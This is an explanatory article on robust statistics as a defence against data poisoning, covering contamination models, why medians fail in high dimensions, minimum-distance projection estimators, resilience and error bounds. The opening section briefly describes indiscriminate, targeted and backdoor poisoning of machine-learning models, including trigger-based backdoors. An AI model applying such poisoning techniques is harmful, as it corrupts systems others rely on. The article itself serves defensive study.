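# Robust learning from poisoned data by projection onto well-behaved distributions

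## What does poisoned data do to an estimate, and why do simple repairs fail?

Robust statistics is the study of how to estimate things from data that are partly wrong. It goes back to the 1960s and 1970s, when John Tukey, Peter Huber and others asked what a statistician can still learn about a population when some of the observations don't come from it. The cause might be innocent, such as a recording mistake or a model that only roughly fits. In machine learning it can also be deliberate, because many models learn from data that strangers can add to or change. Someone who controls a small part of a training set can choose that part to do the most damage, which security researchers call data poisoning. The mathematics is the same for accidents and attacks, because a method that survives the worst possible corruption also survives an accident of the same size.

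The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It sorts attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes a model worse on all inputs until it is useless. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker picks. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch added to an image. Outside the laboratory, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail around 2016 to try to corrupt its spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. Robust estimation applies most directly to indiscriminate poisoning, because its theorems bound the error in one overall quantity, such as an average. Whether it also helps against targeted and backdoor attacks is largely an experimental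 question.

### Measuring how much an attacker has changed

The empirical distribution of a dataset of n points gives each point probability 1/n, so drawing from it means picking a row of the dataset at random. The dataset and this distribution have the same mean, variance and best-fitting regression line. We can therefore treat the dataset as a distribution and ask how far an attacker has moved it.

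The usual measure is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcomes in common. If an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the n data points, the number of points that satisfy a given event, such as "the first coordinate exceeds 5", changes by at most εn, because each replacement changes the count by at most one. Each point has weight 1/n, so the probability of the event changes by at most ε. This holds for every event, so the clean and poisoned empirical distributions are at most ε apart in TV.

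*Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, gives an equivalent definition of TV as the smallest probability that two outcomes, one drawn from each distribution, differ, over all ways of drawing the pair jointly. If we pick a row number at random and read that row in both datasets, the two readings differ with probability at most ε, so TV is at most ε.

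The corruption level ε measures how much of the data the attacker controls, regardless of how far the points have moved. Moving a point slightly counts as much toward the attacker's limit as moving it very far.

### What the attacker can do, and when

In the model from Huber's 1964 paper, the attacker can add outliers but can't remove good data. Each observation comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution the attacker chooses.

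An oblivious attacker can also remove data. This attacker replaces the clean distribution with any other distribution within TV distance ε, for example by cutting off the right tail and adding the same mass on the left. The attacker must choose the change before seeing any data, and the sample is then drawn from the altered distribution without further tampering.

An adaptive attacker inspects the whole sample after it is drawn from the clean distribution, then replaces up to εn of its n points with arbitrary values. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls this strong contamination. It is the contamination model that most closely matches someone who can read a training set and tamper with it. Names vary between papers, so definitions are worth checking. For example, Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, attach Huber's name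 to the adaptive model.

With unlimited data, an adaptive attacker, who sees the sample, has no advantage over an oblivious one, who does not, because the sample matches the distribution it came from. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, therefore ignore the difference between the two when they study the best achievable error. For finite samples, Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that the advantage is at most polynomial in the sample size. They showed that an algorithm that works against an oblivious attacker can be made to work against an adaptive one by running it on a random subsample of a larger dataset. The adaptive attacker fits the corruptions to the full dataset and cannot know which points the subsample will keep.

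This has limited practical use because the larger dataset in their theorem grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. Some increase is unavoidable, though. Blanc and Valiant cite the task of testing the mean of a Gaussian, which needs n points against an oblivious attacker who adds data and on the order of n^(4/3) against an adaptive one.

### From one bad point to a hidden cluster

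A single corrupted point can move the ordinary average, or mean, by any amount. Shifting one of n points moves the mean by 1/n of the shift, so in a dataset of a million entries, one entry that is off by a billion moves the mean by a thousand. An estimator's breakdown point is the corruption level at which its error can become unbounded, and for the mean it is zero.

Old remedies that take little compute work well for one-dimensional data. If an attacker replaces 10% of a large sample from a Gaussian (the bell curve), the median still lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the clean distribution, within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the centre. For lopsided or heavier-tailed distributions, one can drop the most extreme points at both ends and average the rest. *Introduction to robust statistics* (University of Washington lecture notes, 2025) shows that this trimmed mean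 errs by at most a constant times √ε standard deviations, plus the usual sampling error, assuming only bounded variance.

The problem arises when each data point has many coordinates, as an image or a genetic profile does. For example, clean points might come from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, where the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a point is then a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 10,000, and the length is about 100. A sum of so many independent terms varies little relative to its size, so more than 99% of the clean points are between 98 and 102 away from their mean. They form a thin shell, with practically none near the centre.

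Suppose an attacker puts 10% of the data in a single cluster at distance 100 from the true mean. The sample mean becomes 90% of zero plus 10% of a vector of length 100, so it is off by 10. That is a hundred times the error of about 0.1 from a million clean points. The poisoned points can't be identified by their length, because clean points also have length about 100. Diakonikolas and Kane show in their second chapter, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, that in d dimensions, an ε fraction of outliers hidden in the shell shifts the mean by about ε√d.

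### Three repairs, and what they leave behind

Pruning, which means discarding points that lie suspiciously far out, is worth doing because it removes the entry that is off by a billion. But any cut-off has to spare the clean points, so it cannot be much below 100 here, and in general it has to grow with √d. The cluster lies within that cut-off, so even a defender who knew the true mean and drew the smallest sphere around it that spared the clean points would keep every poisoned point, leaving the full error of 10.

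Another idea is to take the median of each coordinate separately. An attacker can exploit this by placing the cluster at the point whose 10,000 coordinates all equal 1, which has length √10,000 = 100 and so lies in the shell. In every coordinate, the data are now 90% standard Gaussian and 10% ones. Half the total mass lies below the clean distribution's 55.6th percentile, so the median moves from 0 to about 0.14. That error is small in any one coordinate, but across all of them it adds up to 0.14 × √10,000, or about 14, which is larger than the plain average's error on the same data.

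This example also shows that a high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a small error. As Diakonikolas and Kane point out, the coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible, in any dimension. Its error stays finite until the attacker controls half the data, but that error can still be ε√d.

The geometric median looks more promising because it treats the point as a whole. It is the location with the smallest total distance to the data. At that location the pulls of all the data points balance, and every point pulls with the same strength whether it is near or far, so an outlier gains nothing by moving further away. In high dimensions the weakness lies with the clean points. Stand at distance t from the true mean, in the direction of the cluster. A typical clean point is about 100 away at nearly a right angle, so most of its pull goes sideways and cancels against the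 pull of other clean points. Only a share t/√(t² + 10,000) points back towards the truth. The cluster's pull is all in one direction. The two sides balance when

0.9 × t/√(t² + 10,000) = 0.1,

which gives t ≈ 11. Here too the repair does slightly worse than the average it was meant to replace. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, used the same balance of forces to prove that the error of the geometric median can grow in proportion to ε√d, even with unlimited data.

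Both medians limit the damage. If the attacker moved the cluster a million units away, the medians would hardly move, while the mean would follow the cluster. But the limit grows with the square root of the dimension. The University of Washington lecture notes *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) attribute this to the reliance on lengths, which are very noisy in high dimensions, and recommend working only with projections of the data onto a line or a few directions.

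That advice can work in theory. Tukey proposed measuring the depth of a location by the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it. The deepest location, the Tukey median, is central in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. For Gaussian data with 10% corruption and a large enough sample, the bound in the University of Washington notes limits its error to about 0.84, whether the data has two dimensions or 10,000. So poisoning alone does not make errors of 10, 11 and 14 unavoidable. However, finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids an explosion in running time as problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A related method that checks a fine enough grid of directions takes time exponential in the dimension. Huber wrote that such estimators "break down by failing to give a timely answer". According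 to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either took exponential time or had an error that grew polynomially with the dimension.

### The projection estimator

The poisoned points in the example do harm only because they line up in one direction. If they had sat at distance 100 in random directions, nobody could have told them from clean points, but their contributions to the mean would have largely cancelled. A defender therefore doesn't need to identify the poisoned points. It is enough to find a plausible clean distribution that could have been corrupted into the observed data, and to compute the estimate from that distribution.

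Without some assumption about the clean data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the mean at any corruption level above zero. If 1% of the observations lie far to the right, an attacker may have put them there, or the true distribution may have 1% of its mass there, and no amount of data can settle which. The means under these two explanations can be arbitrarily far apart. The defender therefore has to decide in advance which distributions are plausible as the clean one and rule out the rest. The plausible distributions form the well-behaved set.

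Write Pₙ for the empirical distribution of the data as received, poison included, M for the well-behaved set, D for a distance between distributions, and θ(q) for the quantity of interest computed from a distribution q. The projection estimator is

Q = arg min { D(q, Pₙ) : q ∈ M },  estimate = θ(Q).

The defender's only design choices are a set of distributions and a distance. The defender finds the distribution Q in the set that is nearest to the data and reports its parameter, θ(Q). For an average, θ(Q) is the mean of Q; for a regression, it is the coefficients that fit Q best. Statisticians call this a minimum-distance functional, and Zhu and colleagues trace it to work by Donoho and Liu in 1988. Finding the nearest distribution doesn't require knowing ε, but a defender who knows ε can stop at any distribution in the set within ε of the data.

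In the running example, let M be the set of distributions whose variance is at most 2 in every direction, and let D be TV. The clean Gaussian belongs to M, but the poisoned data do not, because their variance along the line from the true mean to the cluster is about 900. Turning the poisoned distribution into a member of M requires moving almost all of the cluster's mass, since leaving even 0.02% of the total mass at distance 100 would add 2 to the variance. The variance limit also keeps the moved mass close to the rest. With unlimited data, the mean of the nearest member of M is off by at most about 0.35, compared with 10 for the sample mean.

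## Why does the nearest well-behaved distribution give a good answer?

The projection estimator's guarantee comes from a short geometric argument that works for any set of well-behaved distributions and any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The guarantee holds even though the estimator does not identify which points the attacker changed and usually does not pick the clean distribution.

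Suppose for now that data are unlimited, so there is no sampling noise. Let P* be the clean distribution, P the poisoned distribution that the defender sees, and Q the member of the well-behaved set M nearest to P.

1. The attacker can move the clean distribution by at most ε, so D(P*, P) ≤ ε.
2. P* belongs to M by assumption. Q is the nearest member, so it is at least as close to P as P* is, and D(Q, P) ≤ ε.
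3. By the triangle inequality, D(P*, Q) ≤ D(P*, P) + D(P, Q) ≤ 2ε.

P* and Q are therefore two members of M that lie at most 2ε apart. The estimator's error is the gap between θ(P*) and θ(Q), so it can't exceed the largest such gap between any two members that close together. Statisticians call this largest gap the modulus of continuity:

m(δ) = sup { |θ(p) − θ(q)| : p and q in M, D(p, q) ≤ δ },  error ≤ m(2ε).

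The attacker can push the poisoned distribution P outside M, and usually does. But P is only an intermediate step in the proof and doesn't appear in the bound, which compares members of M with each other. Zhu and colleagues point out that this makes the bound possible to analyse, because nobody has to list the possible attacks.

In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, M contained the distributions with variance at most 2 in every direction, and the attacker controlled 10% of the data. Two members of M within 0.2 of each other in TV share at least 80% of their mass. The variance limit keeps each member's mean within about 0.71 of the shared part's mean, so the two means are at most 1.41 apart. The single-cluster attack caused an error of at most 0.35, and no other attack using 10% of the data can cause an error above 1.41, in any number of dimensions.

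### What the defender needs to know

The projection doesn't use ε, so the error bound depends on the fraction of the data the attacker actually changed. If that fraction is 1%, the error is at most m(0.02), even if the defender feared 10%. Zhu and colleagues add that the projection also doesn't depend on how the defender will measure the error.

The proof uses the fact that Q is the nearest member only in step 2, and only to show that Q lies within ε of P. A defender who knows ε can therefore stop at any member within ε of P. If the search stops at distance ε + δ instead, the bound loosens only to m(2ε + δ).

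The argument still works if the assumption that P* belongs to M is slightly wrong. If P* lies outside M but within δ of some member P′, then P′ is within ε + δ of the observed data, and the same steps put Q within 2(ε + δ) of P′. The modelling error loosens the bound as much as an extra δ of corruption would, and the estimate is close to the parameter of P′.

### A worked example

Let the clean data follow N(0,1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let M contain every N(θ,1), so only the mean θ is unknown. A cumulative distribution function gives, for each x, the probability of a value no greater than x. We measure distance by the largest vertical gap between two such curves, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. It is never larger than the TV distance, because it is the largest difference in probability over a smaller set of events.

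The attacker removes 10% of the mass evenly from the whole curve and sends it to plus infinity. The observed curve is then 0.9Φ(x), where Φ is the curve of N(0,1). Far to the right, the curve of every candidate N(θ,1) approaches 1 while the observed curve approaches 0.9, so no candidate can be closer to the data than 0.1.

The true centre, θ = 0, is at distance 0.1 from the data. A candidate with a negative centre is farther away because its curve rises too early. A candidate with a positive centre has a curve that rises later than the data's, and the largest gap by which the data's curve exceeds it grows with θ. This gap reaches 0.1 at θ ≈ 0.384, where the data's curve is at 0.42 and the candidate's is at 0.32 near x = −0.08. So every θ from 0 to about 0.384 ties for nearest.

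The curves of two Gaussians whose centres are Δ apart differ most at the midpoint, by 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to 2ε = 0.2 gives Φ(Δ/2) = 0.6, so the bound is Δ = 2 × 0.2533 ≈ 0.507. The worst of the tied answers is within this bound.

An attacker can push the answer to the upper end of the range by putting the mass at 5 instead of at infinity, because candidates further to the right then fit very slightly better, which breaks the tie. If the attacker removes the lowest 10% of the mass instead of an even share, the tied candidates run from 0 to 0.507, so the bound can't be lowered for this set and distance.

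### How much better could another estimator do?

In this example the ordinary median does better, since 10% corruption moves it by at most 0.253. That is half the projection's worst error.

No estimator can guarantee an error below 0.253. N(0,1) and N(0.507,1) are 0.2 apart, and an equal mixture of them is 0.1 from each. A defender who sees the mixture can't tell which distribution the attacker started from, and any single answer is at least 0.253 from one of the two centres. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help much. Zhu and colleagues show that any randomised rule is still off by at least half the modulus, with probability at least one half, for at least one of the two starting points.

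The projection's worst-case error is at most twice the best possible, provided that the error behaves like a distance, as the gap between two means does. Suppose some other estimator guarantees an error of at most r. Given P, the clean distribution might be P*, but it might also be Q, since Q is in M and within ε of P. The estimator's answer must therefore be within r of both θ(P*) and θ(Q), so these are at most 2r apart.

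A defender who knows ε can sometimes recover the factor of two by collecting every member of M within ε of the data and reporting the middle of their range. In the worked example, the middle is 0.19 for the even attack and 0.253 for the attack on the lowest 10%. The general version of this rule picks the answer with the smallest worst-case error over all these members, and Zhu and colleagues note that it is optimal with unlimited data. They study the projection instead because its guarantees extend more readily to finite samples. The worst case has to be restricted to members of M because other distributions within ε of the data include some with even more extreme outliers, which would often make the worst-case error infinite.

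The situation changes when the error doesn't behave like a distance. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier labels a point positive if its value X is above a threshold, and the error is the share of points it mislabels. With one choice of their constants, M contains just two distributions. Both have 40% of their mass at X = 0.5, where the true label is always negative, and 40% at X = 3.5, where it is always positive. The remaining 20% is all positive in the first distribution, with 2% at X = 1.5 and 18% at X = 2.5. In the second it is all negative, with 18% at X = 1.5 and 2% at X = 2.5.

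The best threshold for either distribution gets 20% wrong under the other. If the attacker presents an equal mixture, the projection has to pick one of the two, and the resulting threshold may get 20% wrong. A compromise threshold of 2 gets only 2% wrong under either distribution, so the projection's error can be ten times as large. Larger constants can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

### From folklore to theorem

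Statisticians used minimum-distance estimation before they thought of it as a defence against outliers. Millar (1981), in *Robust Estimation Via Minimum Distance Methods*, says that Jerzy Neyman demonstrated its power early on, in work from the 1940s, and that Jacob Wolfowitz made it a general principle in the 1950s. Wolfowitz wanted to solve complicated estimation problems that other methods could not, and he proved that the estimates converge to the truth when the model is right. Millar describes their resistance to outliers as "folklore" for a long time.

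The folklore was a little surprising, because many of the distances came from tests of whether data fit a model, and such tests are often sensitive to outliers. Parr and Schucany (1979), in *Minimum Distance and Robust Estimation*, explained that outliers can raise the distance to every candidate while barely changing which candidate is nearest. The mass at infinity in the worked example had this effect, putting every Gaussian at least 0.1 away.

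They attributed the robustness to distances that measure differences in probability, because a bad point then contributes only its share of the data, however far out it lies. Projection is not robust under every distance. If the distance is the squared difference between two means, the nearest N(θ,1) is the one centred on the sample mean, so the estimator is the average and is no more robust than it. Some distances based on probability also fail. For example, the Anderson-Darling distance gives so much weight to the tails that Parr and Schucany expected it to be drastically sensitive to a wrong assumption about the tails.

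They preferred the Cramér-von Mises distance, which averages the squared gap between two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap. On large samples of clean Gaussian data, the resulting estimate has a variance 9.5% higher than the mean's, while the median's is 57% higher. The estimate's sensitivity to a small amount of contamination, measured as the largest shift per unit of contamination, is 1.53, compared with 1.25 for the median and infinity for the mean.

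The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of two probability densities. *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models* (Beran, 1977) showed that projecting with this distance avoids even the 9.5% loss: it loses nothing in large samples when the model is right, and it also resists small departures from the model. In the worked example, the mass at infinity does not affect the Hellinger projection, which returns exactly 0. If the attacker removes the lowest 10%, the projection returns about 0.31, with no ties.

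The influence curve, a standard diagnostic that tracks the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination at each point, is a poor guide to how robust these estimators are. Lindsay showed why in *Efficiency Versus Robustness* and proved that the estimators have a breakdown point of 50%.

Beran acknowledged that the 1977 proof of robustness was incomplete. Millar then gave what was apparently the first general justification, for distances of the Cramér-von Mises type and for corruption that shrinks as the sample grows. Seven years later, David Donoho and Richard Liu's *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals* (1988) gave a result that covers any distance. Among estimators that give the right answer on members of the model, the projection's sensitivity to corruption, meaning how fast the worst error grows as ε rises from zero, is at most twice the lowest possible,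 and its breakdown point is at least half the highest possible. In problems with enough symmetry, such as locating a centre when shifting all the data should shift the answer by the same amount, the projection reaches the highest breakdown point available to estimators that respect the symmetry.

The robustness is "automatic" in that the defender only has to choose the distance, and the estimator then resists corruption measured by that distance. A commentary in Communications of the ACM lists the connection to Donoho and Liu's work among the statistical insights from the recent revival of robust statistics.

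### Why some distances do better

The factor of two in sensitivity disappears for Hilbertian distances, and the projection is then the least sensitive estimator. A distance is Hilbertian if it comes from a geometry where Pythagoras's theorem holds. The Hellinger and Cramér-von Mises distances are Hilbertian, but KS and TV are not.

To see the difference, let M be a horizontal line in the plane, with the clean distribution P* as a point on it, and let the attacker move P* to a point P above the line. With ordinary distance, the nearest point Q on the line is directly below P. The distance from P* to Q is the horizontal part of the attacker's move, which is never longer than the whole move, so Q is within ε of P*, not just within 2ε. A smooth family of distributions is a curve rather than a line, but a short piece of it is nearly straight, which is why the result concerns small corruptions.

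If we now measure distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, much as KS takes the largest gap between two curves, the points at a given distance from P form a square. As the square grows, it first meets the line along one whole side, and all the points on that side tie for nearest to P. If the attacker moved P* by ε to the right and ε upwards, the tied points run from P* to a point 2ε away, as they did when the attacker took the lowest 10% of the Gaussian.

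### When the estimate jumps

Ties and near-ties also cause trouble when the attack is weak. Donoho and Liu (1988) studied the same family N(θ,1) in a companion paper, *Pathologies of some Minimum Distance Estimators*, and found distributions arbitrarily close to it at which some of these estimates have enormous variance or fail to converge to one value. This can happen with KS, TV and three other non-Hilbertian distances (Lévy, Kuiper and Prohorov), but it did not seem to happen with Cramér-von Mises or Hellinger.

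Moving 5% of the mass of N(0,1) to −4 and another 5% to +4 shows how this can happen with KS. The result is symmetric around 0 and only 0.05 from the clean distribution. In a sample of a million points, each cluster has about 50,000 points, and their sizes typically differ by around 300 by chance. If the right-hand cluster is larger, the largest gap between the data and a centred Gaussian is there. Shifting the Gaussian to the right narrows that gap very slightly, so the nearest Gaussian is the one shifted until a gap elsewhere becomes just as large, which happens at about +0.05. If the left-hand cluster is larger, the estimate ends up near −0.05.

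The median of the same sample is typically off by about 0.0014. With a hundred times more data, the median's error falls tenfold, while the projection's error falls only from about 0.05 to 0.04.

The pathologies don't contradict the guarantee, which limits the estimate's error but not how erratically the estimate moves within that limit. With a KS distance of 0.05, the bound allows an error of 0.25 plus a little for sampling noise, and the estimate never comes near that. How much the erratic movement matters depends on the data. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can cause errors of a quarter of a standard deviation in any estimator, so an extra error of 0.05 matters little. With a million nearly clean points, the same extra error would ruin the estimate.

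The KS distance also makes it harder to say how uncertain an estimate is. Parr and Schucany noted that estimates based on KS don't follow a bell curve in large samples even in the simplest cases, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply. Those intervals can apply with a Hilbertian distance. *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (2025) argues that the estimate then approaches the best-fitting member of the model at the usual 1/√n rate, with bell-shaped errors, even if the data come from outside the model.

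KS is still useful for limiting worst-case error. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) applies a KS projection to Gaussian data in which the chance that a value is missing may depend on the value itself. The worst-case error of this method matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor, except in an intermediate range where it may be larger by a logarithmic factor.

### Corruption that the distance does not cover

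Donoho and Liu called the robustness in their theorem "formal" because the distributions within ε of the model may not include the departures that occur in practice. The proof assumes D(P*, P) ≤ ε, so if the real corruption moves the distribution far in the chosen distance, the bound may be too weak to be useful.

For example, recording Gaussian data to two decimal places changes no value by more than 0.005, and the KS distance between the original and rounded distributions is about 0.002. But the rounded distribution puts all its mass on a grid of points that has probability zero under the Gaussian, so the two are as far apart as distributions can be in TV or Hellinger distance. *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models* raises this as a possible objection to measuring contamination by Hellinger distance. Millar used the same point to argue for distances between cumulative curves,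 which stay small under rounding.

The meaning of ε also depends on the choice of distance. Sending 10% of the mass to infinity moves the distribution by 0.1 in KS or TV distance, but by about 0.23 in Hellinger distance, scaled to have a maximum of 1. So the theorem that the Hellinger projection is the least sensitive estimator applies to corruption measured in Hellinger distance, and doesn't imply that the projection beats the median against every attacker who controls 10% of the data.

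Total variation (TV) distance is a suitable measure of corruption when an attacker replaces rows of a dataset. It works badly when a faulty sensor or an attacker shifts every row a little, because all the data then counts as corrupted.

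## Which distributions count as well-behaved, and how much error does each choice leave?

The well-behaved set M must be small enough that any two members close to each other have similar parameters. This keeps the modulus of continuity small, and with it the bound on the projection's error. But M must also be large enough to contain the clean distribution, because the guarantee assumes that it does.

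The set of Gaussians with variance 1 from the worked example has a small modulus but excludes nearly all real data, which are hardly ever exactly Gaussian. The set of all distributions excludes nothing, but its modulus is infinite. A set can also be easy to learn from when the data are clean and still be too large for robust estimation. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) give an example in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. Each distribution in their family has some mean x, gives probability ε to x, and spreads the rest so thinly that no other value ever repeats. A learner with clean data can find the mean exactly, because x is the only value that appears more than once. But an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the data can replace every copy of x with outliers, which makes the mean impossible to recover.

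### Resilience

Most of the usual assumptions about clean data work for the same reason: they stop a small part of the data from having much influence on the mean. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, turned that reason into a definition. To form a deletion of a distribution p, remove up to a fraction η of its probability mass, from wherever you like, and rescale the rest so that it adds up to 1 again. The distribution p is resilient if no such deletion moves the mean by more than ρ:

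|mean(r) − mean(p)| ≤ ρ for every r left after deleting at most a fraction η of p.

With several coordinates, the bars stand for the length of the vector between the two means.

Suppose 99 people earn 50,000 a year and one earns 10 million. Their mean income is 149,500, and deleting the top earner lowers it to 50,000, so ρ is 99,500 for deletions of 1%. If the top earner made 100,000 instead, the same deletion would move the mean by only 500.

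The worst deletion always removes the most extreme points on one side. The deleted and remaining parts balance around the overall mean, so if the deleted fraction η has its average at distance b on one side, the remaining 1 − η has its average at distance ηb/(1 − η) on the other. So ρ is the average distance of the most extreme points from the mean, multiplied by η/(1 − η). Steinhardt and colleagues prove in general that a distribution is resilient exactly when its tails are thin enough in every direction.

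### The midpoint argument

Resilience bounds the modulus because any two resilient distributions p and q within TV distance η have a deletion in common. This means that removing at most an η fraction of the mass from each, then renormalizing, can produce the same distribution.

1. The region that lies under both curves has area 1 − TV(p, q), which is at least 1 − η. Rescale this shared region to area 1 and call the result r.
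2. Cutting away the part of p that sticks out above q leaves the shared region. That part has mass at most η, so r is a deletion of p, and its mean is within ρ of p's mean.
3. The same holds with p and q swapped, so the mean of r is also within ρ of q's mean.
4. By the triangle inequality, the means of p and q are at most 2ρ apart.

The projection's answer and the clean distribution both belong to M and are at most 2ε apart. So if every distribution in M is resilient to deletions of η = 2ε, the projection's error is at most 2ρ.

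An attacker who replaces points both removes and adds mass. Removing mass changes the mean of a resilient distribution only slightly, but added mass can be arbitrarily far away and shift the mean by any amount. Zhu and colleagues point out that the midpoint r avoids this problem, because adding mass to r to reach q is the same as deleting mass from q to reach r, and q is also resilient. They extend the definition of resilience to regression and other losses.

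### From tails to error rates

To use the bound, a defender needs a value for ρ. Suppose the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction. Delete a fraction η, and look along the direction in which the mean moves. If the remaining part moves by a, the deleted part must have its mean at distance (1 − η)a/η on the other side. The variance is at least what it would be if each part sat entirely at its own mean, so

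σ² ≥ (1 − η)a² + η × ((1 − η)a/η)² = a²(1 − η)/η.

Rearranging gives a ≤ σ√(η/(1 − η)), and this bound is ρ. If an attacker controls 5% of the data, then η = 0.1, ρ = σ/3, and the projection's error is at most 0.67σ in any number of dimensions. The general lemma of Zhu and colleagues, which covers many kinds of tail, gives the slightly weaker bound σ√η/(1 − η).

Thinner tails give a smaller ρ. Suppose the distribution has a bounded k-th moment, meaning that in every direction the k-th power of the distance from the mean averages at most σ^k. If we delete a fraction η of the mass, that average is at most σ^k/η within the deleted part, so the deleted part's mean is at most σ/η^(1/k) from the overall mean. By the seesaw rule, the mean of the remaining part moves by at most ση^(1−1/k)/(1 − η). With η = 2ε, the error is of order σε^(1−1/k). The rate is √ε again for k = 2 and approaches ε as k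 grows.

A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails are at least as thin as those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The most extreme fraction η of the distribution then lies at an average distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/η)) from the mean, so the error is of order σε√(log(1/ε)). The table gives these orders in units of σ, omits constant factors, and uses k = 4 for the bounded moment.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
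|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | √ε | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | ε√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The omitted constants matter a lot when corruption is high. For clean data on the scale of a standard Gaussian, with variance 1 and fourth moment 3 in every direction, the full bounds from the midpoint argument at ε = 0.01 are 0.29 for bounded variance, 0.14 for a bounded fourth moment and 0.11 for sub-Gaussian tails. At ε = 0.1 they are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90. Assuming sub-Gaussian tails rather than only bounded variance therefore reduces the guaranteed error by more than half when 1% of the data are bad, but by only a tenth when 10% are.

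The dimension doesn't appear in these bounds, but it can increase σ, which measures the spread in the direction where the data vary most. For example, images of 10,000 pixels might differ mainly in overall brightness, so that all the pixels rise and fall together, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Along the direction that brightens every pixel equally, the standard deviation is then 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, and the error bound at 5% corruption is about 13. If the pixels varied independently by the same amount, σ would be 0.2 and the bound would be about 0.13.

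### The error that no estimator can avoid

The population limit is the worst-case error that the best estimator makes even with unlimited data. Two distributions in M that an attacker can make look identical give a lower bound on this limit, as the two Gaussians do in the worked example. Any estimate is off by at least half the gap between them for one of the two.

Suppose one distribution has all its mass at 0, and a second has a fraction 2ε of its mass at distance σ/√(2ε) and the rest at 0. Both have variance at most σ², and their means differ by 2ε × σ/√(2ε) = σ√(2ε). An attacker can turn either one into the same distribution, with a fraction ε at the far point, by adding that much there in the first case or removing it in the second. Any estimator must therefore be off by at least half the difference in means in one of the two cases. At ε = 0.05 this is about 0.16σ, compared with a guarantee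 of 0.67σ.

A symmetric pair of distributions raises the lower bound on the error. One has a fraction 2ε of its mass at +L, the other has the same fraction at −L, and both have the rest at 0. Setting L = σ/√(2ε(1 − 2ε)) gives both variance σ². At ε = 0.05, L is 3.33σ and the means are +0.33σ and −0.33σ. In each distribution, the attacker moves half of the mass at L or −L to the opposite end, leaving 5% at each end. The corrupted distributions are then identical, so every estimator errs by at least 0.33σ on one of the two.

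The gap between these two means is 0.67σ, which equals the bound from the midpoint argument, so that bound is tight for distributions with bounded variance. A defender who accepts any member of M within ε of the data could make an error this large by choosing one of the two distributions when the other is the true one.

The same construction works for thinner tails if the far mass is placed closer in, at a distance of about σ/(2ε)^(1/k) under a bounded k-th moment and of order σ√(log(1/ε)) for sub-Gaussian data. The resulting lower bounds on the error match the rates in the table up to constants. Zhu and colleagues prove this for moment conditions and a wide range of similar ones, though the constant in their general lower bound is only 1/20.

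More data can't lower these floors, because both clean distributions lead to the same poisoned one, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that poisoned distribution. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) describes how the best achievable error changes with sample size for one-dimensional data with finite variance. Ordinary sampling error dominates up to about log(2/δ)/ε observations, where δ is the failure probability the defender will accept. Beyond that, the error stays at order σ√ε. With 5% corruption and δ = 1%, the error levels off at roughly 100 observations, ignoring constants. A defender with many thousands of observations therefore gains far more from lowering the corruption level than from collecting more data of the same quality.

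### Why exactly Gaussian data are easier

All of these lower bounds rely on assumptions that allow clean data to have lumps of probability in the tails. If the clean data are exactly Gaussian with a known variance, no member of M has such a lump. The members are shifted copies of one curve, and the attacker has to cover the whole difference between two copies to make them look alike. In the worked example, this put the floor at 0.253 standard deviations for 10% corruption. For smaller ε, the floor is about 2.5ε standard deviations. At ε = 0.05 it is 0.13σ, compared with 0.33σ under bounded variance, and at ε = 0.01 it is 0.025σ, compared with 0.14σ.

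The median reached this floor in the worked example only because a Gaussian is symmetric, so its median equals its mean. In a lopsided distribution the two differ, so using the median to estimate the mean introduces an error even when the data are clean.

### Median-of-means and other routes to the same rates

In one dimension, a defender can get most of these rates without projecting. The median-of-means estimator splits the data at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block, and reports the median of the averages. An attacker who controls εn points can corrupt at most εn blocks, so with more than 2εn blocks, most of the averages stay clean. For example, with 1,000 points and 5% corruption, at least 75 of 125 blocks of 8 points are clean, and each clean average has a standard deviation of about 0.35σ. In general, the block size can be proportional to 1/ε, which makes the error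 of order σ√ε.

De Juan and Mazuelas proved that this works for corruption levels up to 40% and achieves the best possible rate for distributions with finite variance. They proved the same for distributions with infinite variance if some k-th moment with k between 1 and 2 is finite. The rate is then ε^(1−1/k), which matches the resilience calculation.

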